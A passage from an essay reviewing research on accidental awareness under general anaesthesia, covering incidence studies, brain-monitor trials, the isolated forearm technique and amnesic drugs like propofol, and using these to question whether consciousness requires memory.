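The NAP5 rate is about 30 times lower than the rate from repeated interviews. Cook and Pandit suggest that patients might keep quiet because the experience was too trivial to mention or too traumatic to talk about. One man who answered yes in a Brice interview did not want to discuss the matter because he thought it so unimportant, while some NAP5 patients had avoided hospitals for decades. A quarter of the 141 patients waited at least a year to report, often until they needed another anaesthetic. One said the delay was due to a fear of ridicule. That fear was reasonable, since a third of the patients who told staff or family in an earlier study by Samuelsson and colleagues met with scepticism.

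Using the Brice questions does not guarantee a high rate. Pollard and colleagues used a modified version within 48 hours of surgery, as part of a hospital quality programme, and found only about 1 case in 14,600. Critics blamed the early cut-off, but Sandin's team found a third of their cases at the first interview, so the cut-off alone would reduce the rate only to about 1 in 2,000, which is about seven times the rate Pollard's team found. Something else must have differed, perhaps the patients or how carefully staff asked. Errando and colleagues, who interviewed patients repeatedly, found a rate of 1 in 100. The usual figure of 1 to 2 per 1,000 is therefore the most consistent result from careful interviewing, but it is not fixed.

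In NAP5, the rate of reported awareness was 1 in 8,200 for patients who received a neuromuscular blocker and 1 in 135,900 for those who did not, a 16-fold difference. Sandin's team found less than a twofold difference, with awareness in 0.18 per cent of paralysed patients and 0.10 per cent of the others. If both studies are roughly right, about one in 15 paralysed patients who remember being awake reports it unprompted, compared with one in 136 of those who could move. Much of the difference in NAP5 therefore probably reflects which patients report their awareness. Patients who could move may have reported it less often because their experience was milder, or because they alerted the anaesthetist by moving and received more anaesthetic within seconds.

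### Caesareans and the results of 2025 and 2026

Awareness is more common in caesareans under general anaesthesia, partly because anaesthetists keep the anaesthetic light until delivery to protect the baby's breathing. Odor, Bampoe and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence of accidental awareness during general anaesthesia in obstetrics*, questioned 3,115 patients at 72 English hospitals three times over 30 days. Twelve had certain, probable or possible awareness, a rate of 1 in 256, or 1 in 212 for caesareans alone. *Accidental Awareness Under General Anesthesia During Cesarean Section* reports five definite cases among 1,161 patients in Bosnia and Herzegovina, a similar rate.

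NAP5's rate for caesareans was 1 in 670, only about three times lower than the English interview rate. New mothers may have had more chances to mention a memory because midwives kept visiting them, but nobody has tested this. The NAP5 rate is based on 12 reports, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller.

There is much less evidence about patients on ventilators outside the operating theatre, whom doctors may sedate and paralyse for days. NAP5 received six reports from intensive care and did not calculate a rate.

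Researchers learn little about awareness by waiting for patients to report it, as the largest recent trial shows. B-Free, published in 2025, followed 19,768 heart surgery patients in Canada and the United States, and none spontaneously reported awareness. Guo, Cheng and Yi (2026) point out in *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia* that interview-based rates for heart surgery would predict about 80 to 300 cases. NAP5's rate for heart and chest surgery would predict only two or three, in which case a trial of this size would find none about one time in ten by chance. The lack of reports is therefore what one might expect if awareness was as common as ever and nobody asked patients about it.

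Small trials can also overestimate awareness. Guo and colleagues describe a 2026 trial in jaw surgery in which three of 28 patients on placebo counted as aware. They suspect that the patients were unusual or that the method produced false positives. A larger trial, THRIVE, should help settle whether intravenous anaesthesia carries a greater risk of awareness than inhaled gas. It is meant to include 13,000 patients and was still under way in early 2026, according to *ETHER*, a proposal for a European registry of surgical data.

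### Do brain monitors prevent awareness?

The B-Aware trial tested whether monitoring the bispectral index (BIS) reduces awareness in about 2,500 high-risk patients. *Awareness During Anaesthesia* (Sandhu and Dash, 2009) reports that 0.17 per cent of monitored patients later recalled being awake, compared with 0.91 per cent of those under routine care. That is a fivefold reduction, but the counts were small, at about two patients with the monitor and 11 without it.

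B-Aware compared the brain monitor with routine care, so it did not show whether the monitor was better than closely watching the dose. Anaesthetists can measure the anaesthetic gas in a patient's breath at the end of each exhalation, which indicates how much is reaching the blood. They express it relative to the minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), the concentration at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin. A later trial, B-Unaware, assigned 2,000 patients to anaesthesia guided either by BIS, with a target of 40 to 60, or by gas, with a target of 0.7 to 1.3 MAC. Some patients remembered being awake even though their readings were within the target range, and the researchers did not recommend using BIS routinely. Two more trials followed, BAG-RECALL and the Michigan Awareness Control Study. Summarising the evidence, Deis and colleagues say that brain monitoring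 works better than clinical signs alone, but no better than an alarm for low gas concentration.

Two of the Pittsburgh cases show where each method can fail. A woman in her sixties remembered pain and paralysis, although her recorded BIS never went above 55. Her gas concentration had fallen as low as 0.19 MAC, so a gas alarm would have warned the anaesthetist. A woman in her fifties may have remembered being touched, although her BIS never went above 47. She had intravenous anaesthesia, so there was no gas to measure.

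These trials counted memories, so they cannot show whether monitoring prevented experiences or only made patients forget them. Suppose 50 patients in each half of B-Aware woke at some point, and the monitor led anaesthetists to give slightly more drug, enough to stop nine more patients from remembering but not enough to stop anyone from waking. The trial would have produced the same result. This is realistic because anaesthetics block memory at lower doses than they block consciousness. Extra anaesthetic probably prevents some awakenings too, but the trial cannot show how many.

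### Psychological harm

Some patients who remember being awake develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), with flashbacks, constant anxiety and avoidance of reminders of the event. One NAP5 patient could no longer lie flat and saw the anaesthetist's face in their sleep. When Leslie and colleagues followed up patients from B-Aware, five of the seven who had been aware had PTSD, compared with three of 25 similar patients who had not been aware. Seven patients are too few for a reliable rate, and pooled estimates are much lower, at around 15 per cent.

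Studies also differ in what they count as PTSD. Deis and colleagues cite an incidence of 43 per cent after awareness and 16 per cent in matched patients without it. Pandit and colleagues, who had seen the results before publication, explain that these figures came from a symptom checklist. Of 35 aware patients, 15 scored above the cut-off, but only five had the full range of symptoms needed for a diagnosis. The 16 per cent among the matched patients suggests that surgery can be frightening even without awareness. In the English obstetric study, four of the 12 aware patients had a provisional diagnosis of PTSD.

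Longer-term harm seems to depend more on whether the patient was distressed during the episode than on how long it lasted. In NAP5, 55 of the 70 distressed patients (79 per cent) suffered moderate or severe harm, compared with two of the 68 others (3 per cent). But the panel judged both distress and harm from the same reports, and a patient who is still suffering may remember the episode as worse than it was. This could exaggerate the link, but probably doesn't account for all of it.

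Patients' beliefs about what was happening may explain part of their distress. One patient was mistakenly given a paralysing drug before the anaesthetic and feared they were dying of a stroke. The anaesthetist noticed and said, "I know what's happening and I can fix it." The patient's flashbacks stopped after two or three days. Another patient felt abdominal pain but did not worry much about the paralysis because they knew to expect it. Pandit and colleagues therefore advise anaesthetists who suspect that a patient is awake to speak to them reassuringly, and think this is likely to matter more than giving a drug to erase the memory.

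### What a verified memory proves

Patients who can repeat a conversation from the middle of their operation must at least have taken it in, and they were probably conscious, even though an observer would have thought they were not. Implicit memory makes it conceivable that the brain stored a few isolated words without any experience, and that the feeling of having heard them arose later. But patients also remember what they thought and tried to do, such as wondering about the dose or struggling to scream. If all that could happen without experience and only seem conscious afterwards, the same could be true of any ordinary memory, such as eating breakfast.

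Delayed memories also weaken the evidential claim. Twelve of Sandin's 18 patients reported no awareness in the recovery area. A doctor who took that as proof that they had been unconscious would have been wrong about any whose later memories were genuine. A defender of the constitutive claim can reply that these patients did eventually remember, but must then accept that a conscious experience need not be available to memory whenever somebody asks.

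Interviews measure the proportion of patients who wake multiplied by the proportion of those who remember waking. A rate of 1 in 650 could mean that 1 in 650 patients woke and all of them remembered, or that 1 in 13 woke and 2 per cent of those remembered. To tell which is true, researchers need patients to respond during the operation.

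## Surgical patients who answer with a hand and remember nothing

In 1977 the anaesthetist Michael Tunstall described in the *British Medical Journal* a way for a paralysed patient to respond during an operation. He put a tourniquet on one arm, as researchers later did with awake volunteers, and asked the patient to move that hand. Researchers who use this method, now known as the isolated forearm technique, can count how many patients respond, then interview the same patients to see how many remember.

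### How the isolated forearm technique works

University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2* gives the procedure for a study of adults aged 18 to 40:

1. Before the operation, the researchers check that the patient can follow the commands while awake.
2. Staff put a blood-pressure cuff around the forearm that does not have the drip in it.
3. The anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic. Before the neuromuscular blocker, staff inflate the cuff to 50 mmHg above the patient's systolic pressure, the peak pressure of each heartbeat. No blood can then carry the blocker into the hand.
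4. Just before the anaesthetist inserts the breathing tube, a researcher says the patient's name and "squeeze my hand". The anaesthetist learns the result and may give more anaesthetic.
5. Within ten seconds of the tube passing the vocal cords, the researcher starts a second set of commands, which takes less than two minutes. One asks the patient to squeeze twice if in pain.
6. The researcher stimulates a nerve electrically to check that the hand can still move. Without this check, a still hand could simply be a paralysed one.
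7. Staff deflate the cuff after 20 minutes. They inflate it again before any further dose of the blocker.
8. Researchers interview the patient within a day and again after a week.

An arm without blood gradually becomes weak and numb, so the hand can signal for only so long after each inflation of the cuff. By the time staff let the blood back in, most of the blocker has bound to muscle elsewhere or left the circulation, and the hand usually keeps working. Researchers can therefore go on giving commands throughout a long operation.

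A still hand is weaker evidence of unconsciousness than a squeeze is of consciousness. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues warn in *Isolated forearm technique* (2018) that a patient may hear the command but have a forearm too weak to obey it.

### From "amnesic wakefulness" to "general amnesia"

Tunstall began with caesareans, where anaesthesia is usually light. In his 1979 study, 23 of 32 women responded, nearly all in the first ten minutes. He called their condition "amnesic wakefulness". He also kept one patient largely awake but paralysed, "conversing" with her through her hand throughout the operation, which few anaesthetists would now consider ethical.

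Ian Russell, another British anaesthetist, used the technique for decades to test anaesthetics during major gynaecological surgery. Linassi and colleagues list his results:

| Russell's study | Anaesthetic after induction | Responded | Later recalled something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Gas | 18 of 25 | Not recorded |
| 1986 | Gas | 11 of 25 | 1 |
| 1986 | Intravenous | 2 of 30 | 0 |
| 1993 | Midazolam and alfentanil | 23 of 32 | 3 |
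| 1997, with Wang | Gas | 0 of 68 | Unclear |
| 2001, with Wang | Intravenous | 7 of 40 | 0 |
| 2006 | Intravenous, guided by an EEG monitor | 12 of 12 | 4 |
| 2013 | Gas, guided by BIS | 11 of 34 | 0 |
| 2013 | Intravenous, guided by BIS | 16 of 22 | 2 |

In their entry for Russell and Wang's 1997 paper, Linassi and colleagues list five patients with recall. The paper's title begins "Absence of memory", so the five is probably a mistake.

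In the 1993 study, patients received midazolam, an amnesic sedative, and alfentanil, an opioid. During surgery 72 per cent of them responded to commands, but only 9 per cent remembered anything afterwards. Russell said the combination produced "general amnesia" rather than general anaesthesia. A hospital that relied on interviews after surgery would have thought it worked for nine patients in ten.

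The response rate also depended heavily on the drugs and the dose, ranging from no patients in 1997 to all of them in 2006. Russell found combinations that left most patients responsive, but his studies cannot show how often this happens in ordinary operations.

### Responses after intubation in routine practice

Robert Sanders and colleagues tested whether 260 adults under routine anaesthesia at six hospitals would respond to commands after intubation. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports that 12 of them (4.6 per cent) did. Five of the 12 squeezed a second time to signal that they were in pain. None of the 253 patients questioned later recalled anything from the operation.

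The 12 who responded were younger on average than the others, at 39 compared with 51. Half showed signs of the body's stress response, which can include a fast pulse and sweating, compared with 2.4 per cent of those who did not respond. These signs could alert an anaesthetist, but the other half of the responders did not show them.

Among patients under 40, the rate was 11 per cent. Richard Lennertz, Sanders and colleagues therefore ran a second study of that age group, published online in 2022 and in print in 2023. Of the 338 patients aged 18 to 40 who completed it, 37 responded after intubation, again 11 per cent. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), nearly half of those who responded also signalled pain, and nobody remembered the commands.

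Women responded more often than men (13 per cent compared with 6 per cent). ScienceAlert's *Some people are still conscious under anaesthesia* reports that the two sexes received similar doses of propofol for their weight, and that the researchers did not think the small differences in dose explained the result. The size of the gap is uncertain because only six men responded.

Giving anaesthetic continuously until intubation also seems to make patients less likely to respond. A single injection of propofol starts to wear off within minutes, while the anaesthetist is still waiting for the blocker to work. Patients who received anaesthetic continuously had less than half the odds of responding. They were not randomly assigned to receive it that way, but the 2017 study found a similar pattern with anaesthetic gas.

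Both rates cover only a couple of minutes, before surgery begins. Intubation is a strong stimulus, so it is a likely moment for a lightly anaesthetised patient to wake. The rates therefore don't show how many patients are awake when the surgeon starts cutting.

### The nonsense sentences

A patient's hand might close because of the tube in the windpipe, or because any voice close to the ear rouses them slightly. To check for this, Lennertz and colleagues also spoke nonsense sentences that required no response. They randomly assigned each patient to one of four sequences of commands. trials.co's *ConsCIOUS2 Study of the Isolated Forearm Technique Commands*, a copy of the trial's registration, gives the purpose as "to assess for non-specific responses".

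Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the reverse. If the words had made no difference, each of these 17 patients would have been equally likely to fall into either group, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 5 per cent of the time. The words therefore probably made a difference, but the evidence is not strong.

The other 20 presumably moved after both kinds of sentence, so they do not affect the coin-toss calculation. In total, about 33 patients moved after a command and 24 after nonsense. If chance produced the four responses to nonsense alone, it probably also produced about four of the 13 responses to the command alone. That leaves about nine patients, or just under 3 per cent of the 338, whose movement clearly depended on the command.

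The 20 could still have been conscious. They had practised squeezing a researcher's hand before the operation, so a groggy patient might have heard the voice, misunderstood the sentence and guessed that it was a request for another squeeze. Others may have been moving because of the tube. The answers about pain are slightly stronger evidence, because two squeezes in reply to a question are less likely to happen by accident than one movement, though a restless patient could sometimes squeeze twice by chance.

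The 11 per cent is therefore best read as the share of patients who moved in response to speech or at about the same time as it. The share who understood the command could be between about 3 and 10 per cent.

### Why the 2018 meta-analysis found a higher rate

Linassi and colleagues combined 22 studies of the technique and found that 393 of 1,131 patients (35 per cent) had responded at some point. This is more than seven times the 2017 rate, even though the total includes Sanders's 260 patients. Without them, the rate would be 44 per cent.

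Caesareans account for part of the difference. Excluding Sanders's patients, 52 per cent of caesarean patients in the combined data responded, compared with 37 per cent of patients having other surgery. The rate for other surgery is still far above the 4.6 per cent among Sanders's patients.

Two anaesthetists on Linassi's team, who did not know the results, classified 16 of the 34 anaesthetic regimens as light and the others as adequate. Without Sanders's patients, the response rate was 43 per cent under the light regimens and 44 per cent under the adequate ones. Either the ratings were a poor guide to how deeply patients were anaesthetised, or something other than light anaesthesia caused the high rates.

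The ratings were probably too crude. Russell's 2013 gas study was rated adequate, yet its typical gas concentration was only 0.3 MAC, less than half the B-Unaware trial's lower limit of 0.7 MAC. Russell was testing whether BIS could detect consciousness, so he kept it between 55 and 60, near the top of the recommended range. Many of the other researchers were also testing whether their chosen regimens would fail. Several kept giving commands during surgery, which gave patients more chances to respond and exposed them to more pain.

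The 35 per cent therefore comes from mostly small experiments with very different drugs, and is not the chance that a typical patient will be awake. The 2017 rate is much closer to ordinary practice, but it covers such a short period that the share of patients who would respond at some point in an operation could well be higher. Sanders and colleagues called the rate conservative.

### How little it means to remember nothing

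The 2023 study recorded both responses and later memories, so it can show how much a patient's lack of memory should change an observer's mind. None of the 37 patients who responded remembered the commands. If each had at least an 8 per cent chance of remembering, the chance that all 37 would forget was less than 5 per cent. The chance of remembering is therefore probably below about 8 per cent.

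Of 1,000 similar patients, about 110 would respond after intubation and 890 would not. If 8 per cent of those who respond remember it, about nine people would remember responding and 101 would not. The other 890 have no response to remember, so 991 patients would report no memory, and 101 of them, or 10.2 per cent, would have responded. A patient's report of remembering nothing should therefore lower the estimated chance that they responded only from 11 per cent to about 10 per cent.

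The calculation assumes that the researchers interviewed all 37, that an interview in the following week would have revealed any memory, and that the next patient resembles those in the study. It also treats the 11 per cent as exact, although with a sample this size the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 15 per cent. For a group of mixed ages, the same calculation starts from 4.6 per cent and gives about 4.2 per cent.

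The 8 per cent limit might be too low. One of the 338 patients clearly recalled the surgery, though not the commands. If this patient was one of the 37 responders, the limit rises to about 12 per cent. The older experiments suggest a similar figure. In the studies from Linassi's list that recorded recall, excluding the doubtful 1997 entry, 203 patients responded and 25 recalled something, which is also 12 per cent if all 25 had responded. If the chance of remembering is 12 per cent, a lack of memory lowers the estimate from 11 per cent to 9.8 per cent, so the conclusion hardly changes.

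In routine practice the chance of remembering may be lower. Careful interviews find that about 1 patient in 650 (0.15 per cent) recalls being aware. If 4.6 per cent respond after intubation, that rate implies that only about one in 30 of them remembers. Some patients who report awareness woke at other times, so the proportion who remember responding after intubation may be lower still.

So far these are probabilities of having responded, and some responders may not have been conscious. If only the nine or so whose movement clearly depended on the command were conscious, the starting estimate is just under 3 per cent. Nine patients without a memory show only that the chance of remembering is probably below 28 per cent, so a lack of memory could lower the estimate to about 2 per cent. That drop is proportionally larger, but most of the original doubt would remain.

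The evidential claim therefore fails here. A patient's lack of memory is almost no help in deciding whether they were awake just after intubation. Most patients probably weren't, but the evidence for this is that most did not respond when researchers tested them.

### Responses during apparently unconscious EEG patterns

Brain monitors do not reliably show when a patient can respond. In Russell's 2013 gas study, 11 women responded to commands 32 times in total, and the BIS monitor indicated consciousness for only 17 of those responses. It also indicated consciousness 660 times when nobody moved, so only about one alarm in 40 coincided with a response. An anaesthetist could not act on such a signal, even though some of the other alarms may have been correct, since a conscious patient can lie still.

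In that study, the median BIS when patients responded was 60, and a quarter of the readings were 50 or lower, near the middle of the range recommended for surgery. In the 2017 study, patients who responded after intubation averaged 52 on the depth monitors, compared with 43 for the others. This difference was in the expected direction, but the readings varied so much that many patients in the two groups had similar values.

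The EEG can also mislead. Under common anaesthetics, strong alpha waves and slower delta waves often appear together at the front of the head, and anaesthetists may take this pattern as a sign of unconsciousness. Gaskell, Hight and colleagues (2017) reported in *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia* that patients could respond to commands while showing this pattern. This is another reason not to rely on alpha waves, although they did well in Halder's six volunteers, who were either fully awake or heavily sedated. Patients who respond under anaesthesia are somewhere in between.

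Researchers are now studying deeper parts of the brain. For *Correlates of connected consciousness assessed by the isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia* (2024), Montupil, Alnagger and colleagues anaesthetised 25 healthy volunteers in an fMRI scanner with propofol and an opioid, and paralysed them except for one forearm. They then reduced the propofol, applied a painful stimulus and asked closed questions. Ten of the 25 volunteers responded.

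In those who responded, activity in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, was more closely linked to activity in the default mode network, a set of regions most active when people are not doing a task. The thalamus was less closely linked to the network people use to control their attention and plans. The regions for hearing and movement were also more closely linked to each other, as one might expect in people following spoken instructions.

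These differences may partly reflect the dose. Montupil and colleagues adjusted the propofol for each volunteer, so those who responded may have had less. The researchers also found a stronger link between the default mode network and the hippocampus, and suggest that this link might preserve the ability to form memories. That would be surprising, given how few surgical patients remember responding. To test it, researchers would need to compare scans of responders who later remember with scans of responders who don't.

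### Pandit's intermediate state

Anaesthetists disagree about what it is like to be one of these patients. Jaideep Pandit, who helped to lead NAP5, thinks that many are in an intermediate state he calls "dysanaesthesia", in which sensation is separated from ordinary perception. They may know that someone is touching them or speaking, but in a neutral way, without pain and sometimes as if it were happening to someone else. In *On the 'incidence' and 'nature' of accidental awareness during general anaesthesia*, Pandit (2015) uses this idea to explain why patients report so little awareness unless someone asks, since a neutral memory gives them little reason to mention it.

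In a debate published the same year, Pandit, Russell and Wang argued over how to interpret the movements. Pandit proposed a numerical scale that runs from no response to moving without being asked in order to alert the researcher. He thinks each kind of response reflects a different mental state, and that some of these states are acceptable during surgery. His main evidence is that patients hardly ever use the free hand to attract attention, which someone fully awake during an operation would surely do.

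Russell and the psychologist Michael Wang replied that the kinds of response are not so distinct, and that the technique prevents patients from showing more. A patient has one hand to use, has practised waiting for instructions, and usually receives more anaesthetic soon after the first squeeze. Russell and Wang think the safest rule is to treat any patient who responds to a command as conscious. They fear that if anaesthetists regard some responses as harmless, more patients will wake up fully.

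The replies in the more recent studies give each side some support. In the 2023 study, 20 patients moved after both commands and nonsense, while 13 moved only after commands, so the responders were probably not all in the same state. Some may have heard a voice without understanding the words, which fits Pandit's idea of a range of states. But the answers about pain do not fit his description of dysanaesthesia. Five of 12 responders in the 2017 study, and nearly half of 37 in the 2023 study, squeezed twice to signal that they were in pain. Pandit could say that they noticed the pain without minding it, as some people do on strong opioids. Their answers cannot settle this, because the researchers asked whether the patients had pain, not how much it bothered them.

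Tunstall's "conversation" with the caesarean patient supports Russell and Wang. Her anaesthetist deliberately kept her awake and went on talking to her, and she did much more than squeeze a hand once. Other patients might have done the same if their anaesthetists had not put them back under. But she was less deeply anaesthetised than most, so her case does not show that every patient who squeezes once could have held a conversation.

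If Pandit's theory is correct, these experiences are milder, but the patients are still conscious, because someone who perceives an incision neutrally still perceives it. Whether surgery should go ahead on a patient in this state depends partly on the separate question of whether forgotten pain matters. In practice Russell and Wang's rule seems right, because an anaesthetist who sees a squeeze cannot tell whether the patient is frightened, and giving more anaesthetic usually does little harm.

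### Patients who were never paralysed

Pandit also tested patients who had received no neuromuscular blocker and so needed no tourniquet. He gave 100 people having urological surgery a command every two minutes, from the start of the anaesthetic until they woke. Twenty-four moved during the operation, but none moved to a command. Even when patients were moving to get rid of the breathing device at the end, they did not respond to commands until they had woken up. He reported a further study in *Absence of Movement to Command With a Pseudo-"Isolated Forearm Technique"* (2025). Across the two studies, none of 300 patients responded to a command.

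If 4.6 per cent of them had been able to respond, about 14 would have done so, which means chance does not explain the difference. In *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, Pandit argues that paralysis itself wakes the brain. His explanation begins with the "efference copy", a record of each command to the muscles that the brain compares with what the body then does. An earthworm pulls back when something touches it but not when it feels the ground as it crawls, apparently because its nervous system allows for its own movements. Pandit suggests that under light anaesthesia, a paralysed patient's brain sends commands to move, detects no movement, and becomes more alert because of the mismatch, whereas a patient who can move has no mismatch and stays asleep.

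A simpler explanation is that anaesthetists give more anaesthetic when a patient moves, as happened with the 24 patients who moved in the first study. An unparalysed patient whose anaesthesia is becoming lighter is likely to twitch or grimace before becoming alert enough to obey a command, and the extra anaesthetic then prevents the response the researcher is waiting for. A paralysed patient can't give this warning. The patients in Pandit's studies also breathed for themselves through a device that sits above the windpipe, which is less irritating than a tube through the vocal cords.

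Pandit reports that the anaesthetic levels in his two studies were about as low as in many forearm studies, which counts against dose as the explanation, although similar monitor readings do not guarantee similar brain states. He also admits that forearm patients have been prepared to expect commands, which could make them more responsive, and that his theory explains the pattern only after the fact. He says the theory makes no testable prediction, but a randomised trial could test its main assumption. Researchers could prepare every patient the same way, give them all the same anaesthetic, and randomly assign half to receive a blocker everywhere except one forearm. If Pandit is right, more of the paralysed half should respond to commands, provided that nobody increases the anaesthetic when patients in the other half twitch. That condition would be hard to meet ethically during surgery, but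 volunteers could take part without an operation.

Even if Pandit is right about paralysis, forearm patients could still be conscious when they respond. He argues that obeying a command takes more mental ability than an aimless jerk, and that partial paralysis makes the brain more alert. On that view the responders are more awake than unparalysed patients on the same dose, which brings him closer to Russell and Wang. His being right about paralysis would matter mainly for deciding how far the 4.6 and 11 per cent figures apply to patients who receive no blocker, and they may hardly apply at all.

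### A response without a later memory

A patient who squeezes twice to report pain and remembers nothing a week later seems to be a counterexample to the constitutive claim. Roughly 20 patients in the two large studies signalled pain.

To answer the question about pain, a patient had to understand it, check for pain and remember that two squeezes meant "yes". This counts against comparing these patients with sleepwalkers, as a defender of the constitutive claim could do to deny that they were conscious. People coming round in the recovery room answer the same kind of question and often forget doing so, but hardly anyone concludes that they felt nothing when they asked for pain relief. The comparison with sleepwalkers is more plausible for patients who also moved after hearing nonsense, so the argument should not rely on those weaker cases.

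Another defence is that the patients formed memories but could not retrieve them. Interviews test only explicit recall, and a patient might keep some implicit memory of the voice or the pain. But *Monitoring depth of anaesthesia by EEG*, a 2003 tutorial for anaesthetists, notes that patients who clearly responded to commands may later show neither explicit nor implicit memory of being awake. If a defender replies that a better test would find a memory, the claim rests on memories for which there is no evidence, and it offers no way to identify an unconscious patient.

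The experiments do not count against the weaker view that consciousness requires working memory, since patients who obeyed the commands must have had some.

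## Drugs that block memory, and what the brain still records

Doctors often give patients drugs that leave them awake but make them forget the procedure. For an endoscopy, or a small operation under local anaesthetic, they may use midazolam or a low dose of propofol. The patient becomes drowsy but still turns over when asked, answers questions and says if something hurts. An hour later, many remember little or nothing of it. Because these patients can talk, doctors can tell that they are conscious without using a tourniquet or a scanner.

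Obstetricians used the same approach in the early twentieth century under the name "twilight sleep". In Freiburg, Bernhard Krönig and Carl Gauss gave women in labour morphine for pain and scopolamine to block memory. Many cried out during the birth but afterwards said they had felt nothing. Gauss adjusted the dose with a memory test. About half an hour after showing a woman an object, he asked whether she had seen it before, and gave more scopolamine if she recognised it. He considered the dose sufficient if she forgot the object, even if she still groaned and answered his questions.

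People in this state can seem entirely normal. McCredie (2014), in *Memories removed*, describes coming round from an operation to hear people talking about Antarctica, and weakly correcting one of them about polar bears. She told a nurse that these were odd first words. The nurse replied that they had already talked about McCredie's job. McCredie also forgot a visit from her surgeon, although she had asked him several questions and seemed lucid. Going by memory alone, she would have dated her return to consciousness too late.

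Such conversations are stronger evidence against the constitutive claim than a hand squeeze in the operating theatre. A squeeze might be a coincidence or a reflex, but a person who explains her job has understood a question and composed an answer. If she was conscious then, awareness that can respond to the world doesn't require a memory that lasts until the evening. A defender of the claim could still say that such awareness requires a memory lasting some minutes, so it matters how quickly these drugs make people forget.

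### Where the drugs act

GABA is the brain's main inhibitory messenger. When it binds to a GABA-A receptor on a nerve cell, a channel opens, chloride usually flows in, and the cell becomes less likely to fire. Midazolam and propofol strengthen this effect. Scopolamine instead blocks a type of acetylcholine receptor. *Neuropsychopharmacological effects of midazolam on the human brain* describes anterograde amnesia as midazolam's main effect on memory.

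GABA-A receptors are built from varying subunits, and those with the α5 subunit are common in the hippocampus. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, reviews experiments on mice given etomidate, another anaesthetic that acts on GABA-A receptors. Etomidate increased the steady background inhibition in part of the hippocampus and weakened long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of connections between nerve cells that probably underlies much of memory. Normal mice given the drug did badly on memory tests, but mice bred without the α5 subunit did not, even though etomidate sedated them about as much. The mice without α5 also lost the righting reflex, which returns a mouse to its feet when it is placed on its back and which laboratories use as a rough stand-in for consciousness.

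One drug can therefore cause amnesia and unresponsiveness through partly different receptors. The experiments used etomidate in mice, so they don't prove that midazolam and propofol work the same way in people, but human evidence supports the idea. Kordas describes 25 volunteers who did a listening task on a dose of propofol too low to make them unresponsive. Activity in the hippocampus became less closely linked to activity in the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain, and the change was related to how well the volunteers later remembered.

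In *Drug-induced Amnesia Is a Separate Phenomenon from Sedation*, Veselis, Reinsel and Feshchenko (2001) concluded that the drugs do not cause amnesia merely by making people sleepy. They tested this explanation because drowsy people pay less attention and so remember less. They gave 65 volunteers midazolam, propofol, thiopental, an opioid or an inactive treatment. A computer-controlled pump took each volunteer through five steady concentrations, none high enough to cause unconsciousness, while they listened for a target tone and pressed a button when they heard it. Sedation and memory correlated with different features of the brain's electrical response to the tones.

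### Failing to encode and failing to consolidate

When a person cannot recall a conversation hours later, researchers need an earlier test, given while the drug is still acting, to tell whether the person never encoded the conversation or lost it during consolidation.

In *Information Loss over Time Defines the Memory Defect of Propofol* (2004), Veselis, Reinsel and colleagues gave volunteers a continuous recognition task. The volunteers heard a long series of words and had to indicate whether each was new or a repeat. Some words were repeated after 6 seconds, with one other word in between, so volunteers could recognise them using working memory. Others were repeated after 33 seconds, with ten words in between, which is too many for most people to keep in mind. The researchers tested recognition again later in the day.

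| Recognised after 6 seconds | Recognised after 33 seconds | Recognised hours later | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Attention or working memory |
| Yes | No | No | Encoding into longer-term memory |
| Yes | Yes | No | Consolidation (or later retrieval) |

The 83 volunteers received propofol, thiopental, dexmedetomidine or a placebo, at doses whose effects ranged from imperceptible to complete unresponsiveness. The researchers divided those who could still respond into better and worse performers on the 33-second test. This was sensible because a volunteer too sleepy to take in the words would have no memory of them to lose. Among the better performers, those on propofol had taken the words into longer-term memory but later lost an unusual number of them, which is the pattern in the last row of the table. The paper's title identifies this loss of information over time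 as the defining feature of propofol's effect on memory.

Higher doses also interfere with the earlier stages. In *EEG and memory effects of low dose infusions of propofol*, ten volunteers received an infusion that sedated them but left them able to do cognitive tasks. Even during the infusion, they could hold fewer words in mind than usual and were much worse at recalling and recognising a word list. Nine later had partial amnesia for complicated pictures they saw while on the drug. How sleepy they felt did not explain their poor memory.

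These results seriously weaken the fallback position that consciousness needs a memory lasting some minutes. Some volunteers on propofol could recognise a word after half a minute, so requiring a memory of only that length would count them as conscious. But it would be odd to say that a volunteer who recognised several words after 6 seconds, and not after 33, had heard none of them. Defenders of the position have to keep shortening the required time until they are left with the weaker view that consciousness requires working memory.

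If propofol disrupts consolidation, it might also erase things that people learned just before the injection. Moon, Esfahani-Bayerl and colleagues (2020), in *Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans*, found some evidence of this. People who had learned a list of words shortly before propofol anaesthesia recalled fewer of them afterwards. In a 2025 follow-up, *Propofol differentially modulates the consolidation of schema-related and -unrelated memory*, the same group did not find this loss for a mixed list of words. The researchers suggest that the results differed because the first study always presented the words in the same order, so people could link each word with its neighbours, while the second kept changing the order. That is possible, but two studies with different results don't establish that propofol impairs memories formed before the injection.

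McCredie recounts a well-known case that seems to show that propofol can erase memories from before the injection. A young woman having a biopsy under local anaesthetic overheard that she had a "really, really bad cancer" and became extremely distressed. The anaesthetist quickly gave her propofol, and afterwards she didn't remember the remark. In a note added to McCredie's article two days later, a medical editor reported that a senior anaesthetist doubted that these drugs erase anything from before the injection. If the woman had already received a sedative such as midazolam, that drug could have prevented the memory from lasting, and the propofol would only have ended her distress. Either way, she was conscious of the remark when she heard it.

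### Between forgetting and unresponsiveness

The volunteers with partial amnesia for pictures had an average of 0.86 micrograms of propofol per millilitre of blood serum. People given propofol alone typically stop responding to speech at around 2 to 4 micrograms per millilitre, depending on their age and how researchers measure the concentration. In a small dose-finding trial of midazolam, all three patients given 0.06 milligrams per kilogram of body weight had amnesia, and none given less than 0.02 did. Anaesthetists usually need 0.2 milligrams per kilogram or more to start a general anaesthetic with midazolam alone. With both drugs, memory begins to fail at perhaps a third or less of the dose that stops people from responding.

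A simple model shows how many people can be awake and forgetting in this range. Pharmacologists often describe the fraction of people who show an effect at a concentration C as

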